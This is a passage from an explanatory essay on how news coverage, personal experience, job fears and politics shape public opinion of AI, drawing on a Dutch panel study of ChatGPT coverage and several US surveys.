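Testing whether news causes these beliefs requires linking particular people to the stories they were likely to see. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year. Their paper, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, examined whether news outlets were spreading a moral panic, a period in which public alarm grows out of proportion to the threat.

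Researchers collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by 17 Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023. Software labeled each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels agreed fairly well with a person's on a sample of 100 sentences. Over the same months, the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. In an earlier survey, the panel members had reported how many days a week they read each outlet.

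Dubèl and colleagues then estimated each person's exposure to the tone of the news:

exposure = sum over all outlets of (days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

The article count covered the four weeks before each survey, and tone ran from −1 to 1. Someone who read one newspaper five days a week would score 5 × 20 × −0.1 = −10 if that paper had published 20 articles with an average tone of −0.1. A second measure left out tone.

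Exposure to more coverage made people more likely to hear of ChatGPT. The share who had heard of it rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. Someone who hadn't yet heard of it had a 49% chance of learning about it by the next survey if their exposure was average, 54% if it was one standard deviation above average, and 45% if it was one standard deviation below.

The tone of coverage made no detectable difference to opinions. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 in the first survey and 3.59 in the last. People who saw more negative coverage did not become more negative than others, after adjustment for their previous answer, age, education, television and social media use, and general optimism about technology. The published margins of error are consistent with an effect of up to roughly 0.12 points between one survey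 and the next for someone who saw considerably more negative news than average, which is small on a seven-point scale.

The exposure measure is crude, because a subscriber may read the sports pages and skip everything about AI. Such errors tend to hide real effects, but the same measure detected that coverage spread awareness, so a large effect on opinion should have shown up too. Dubèl and colleagues also had little alarming coverage to study, since the share of negative sentences in Dutch coverage of ChatGPT fell during 2023. Their respondents came from an online panel that may not represent the country. The study is good evidence that ordinary news didn't turn Dutch readers against ChatGPT in 2023, but it can't show what two weeks of stories about human extinction would do.

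Gottfried and colleagues' American figures fit the Dutch result. Among people who had heard nothing about AI, a small group of 127, half were unsure how it would affect society. Among those who had heard a little, 41% expected a negative effect and 13% a positive one, compared with 39% and 20% among those who had heard a lot. Hearing about AI seems to give people an opinion. Those who have heard the most are slightly more hopeful, perhaps because they include more men, wealthier people and regular users.

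Another American result is better evidence for the influence of news. People are gloomier about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. For society, 40% expect a negative effect and 16% a positive one, while for their own lives the figures are 31% and 23%. People know their own lives directly but learn about the rest of society largely from others, including journalists. They also tend to assume that misfortune will happen to somebody else, so news may explain only part of the difference.

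### Other reasons to dislike AI

Chatbot use and concern about AI have both risen since 2022, most strikingly among the young. This is evidence against the idea that people are hostile to AI because it is unfamiliar. Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, a larger share than in any older group. Adults under 30 are about evenly divided over whether chatbots help or hurt their own creativity.

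Using AI more doesn't reliably make people dislike it. Asian American adults use chatbots even more than young adults do (70%), and more of them expect AI to have a positive effect on society than a negative one. Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate, but women are clearly more pessimistic about AI. What people use AI for, and whether they chose to, probably matters more than how often they use it. For example, a student may use a chatbot every day because her classmates do, and resent it.

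People's explanations suggest that experience shapes their views as well as headlines. Among those who told Kennedy and colleagues that the risks of AI were high, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy. One teacher wrote about children losing their curiosity. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% worried about people's ability to control AI. The most common worry is about something a parent or teacher can see at first hand, but news stories cover it too, and people don't always know where their opinions came from.

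Fear of job losses is the explanation that best fits the trends in concern by age. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose 12 points among adults under 30, 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, 5 points among those 65 and older, and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. Concern about AI followed the same order, rising 16 points among adults under 30 and 4 points among those aged 30 to 49, holding steady among those 65 and older, and falling 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. Four age groups are too few to prove much, and general pessimism could explain both trends. But young adults' worry may have grown most because people starting their careers have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners. Part of that fear may still come from the press, since few young people can see for themselves whether AI is reducing hiring across the economy.

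Most Americans also distrust companies to develop AI responsibly. The share was 59% in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Accurate reporting on companies' conduct could cause some of this distrust, and readers who trust a company less because it behaved badly have not been misinformed.

Politics also affects the answers. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The parties hardly differed in their distrust of AI companies in 2024, but 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now distrust them. Some AI executives became political figures over the same period, and conservative and liberal outlets stress different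 dangers. Uniformly hostile coverage would have pushed both parties in the same direction.
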